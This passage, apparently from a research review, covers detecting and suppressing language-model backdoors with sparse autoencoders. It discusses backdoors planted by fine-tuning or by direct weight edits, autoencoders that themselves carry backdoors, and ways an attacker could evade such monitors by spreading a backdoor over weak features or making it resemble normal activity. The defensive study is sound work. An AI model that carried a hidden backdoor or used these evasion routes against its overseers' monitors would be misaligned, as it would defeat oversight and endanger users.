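Choosing the best of five features gives the autoencoder an advantage, since a defender wouldn't know in advance which one to use. The features also came from three source backdoors, while the average difference came from only one. But feature 25828 alone matched or beat the average difference on all six backdoors, so the autoencoder probably does add something. Neither approach worked well on the backdoor that the attacker planted by editing the weights directly.

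The method needs a clean model, an autoencoder that fits it and triggered prompts for a few known backdoors, but not the trigger of the backdoor the defender is looking for. A defender could therefore plant some practice backdoors, find the features they share and monitor those features in suspect copies of the model. This is more practical than methods that require the attacker's trigger, provided that the attacker's backdoor uses the same features.

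### Missed triggers, side effects and compromised tools

Barez and colleagues list several known faults of sparse autoencoders. In feature splitting, one concept splits into several narrower features, so an auditor who suppresses one piece of a trigger may leave the rest. In feature absorption, a general feature unexpectedly fails to activate in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. Training autoencoders from different random starting points can also produce different features for the same model. Zeng and colleagues add that an autoencoder with a high reconstruction error may miss the relevant direction.

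Suppressing a feature can also damage normal behaviour, especially if it is one of the mixed features that the model uses for ordinary inputs. Clamping to the pretrained model lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.4 percentage points on tasks with a fixed set of answers, and the effect on longer pieces of writing could be larger. Earlier work on Gaperon found that disrupting all the activations that carry the trigger's signal could weaken the backdoor but also harm the model's normal abilities.

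The autoencoder itself needs securing. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) showed that an autoencoder from an untrusted source can introduce a backdoor into an otherwise clean system.

Kumar warns, as do Zeng and colleagues, that an attacker who knows how these methods work could evade them by spreading a backdoor over many weak features or making it resemble normal activity. Neither study tested such an attack, so their detection and suppression rates apply only to backdoors that were not designed to evade an autoencoder.
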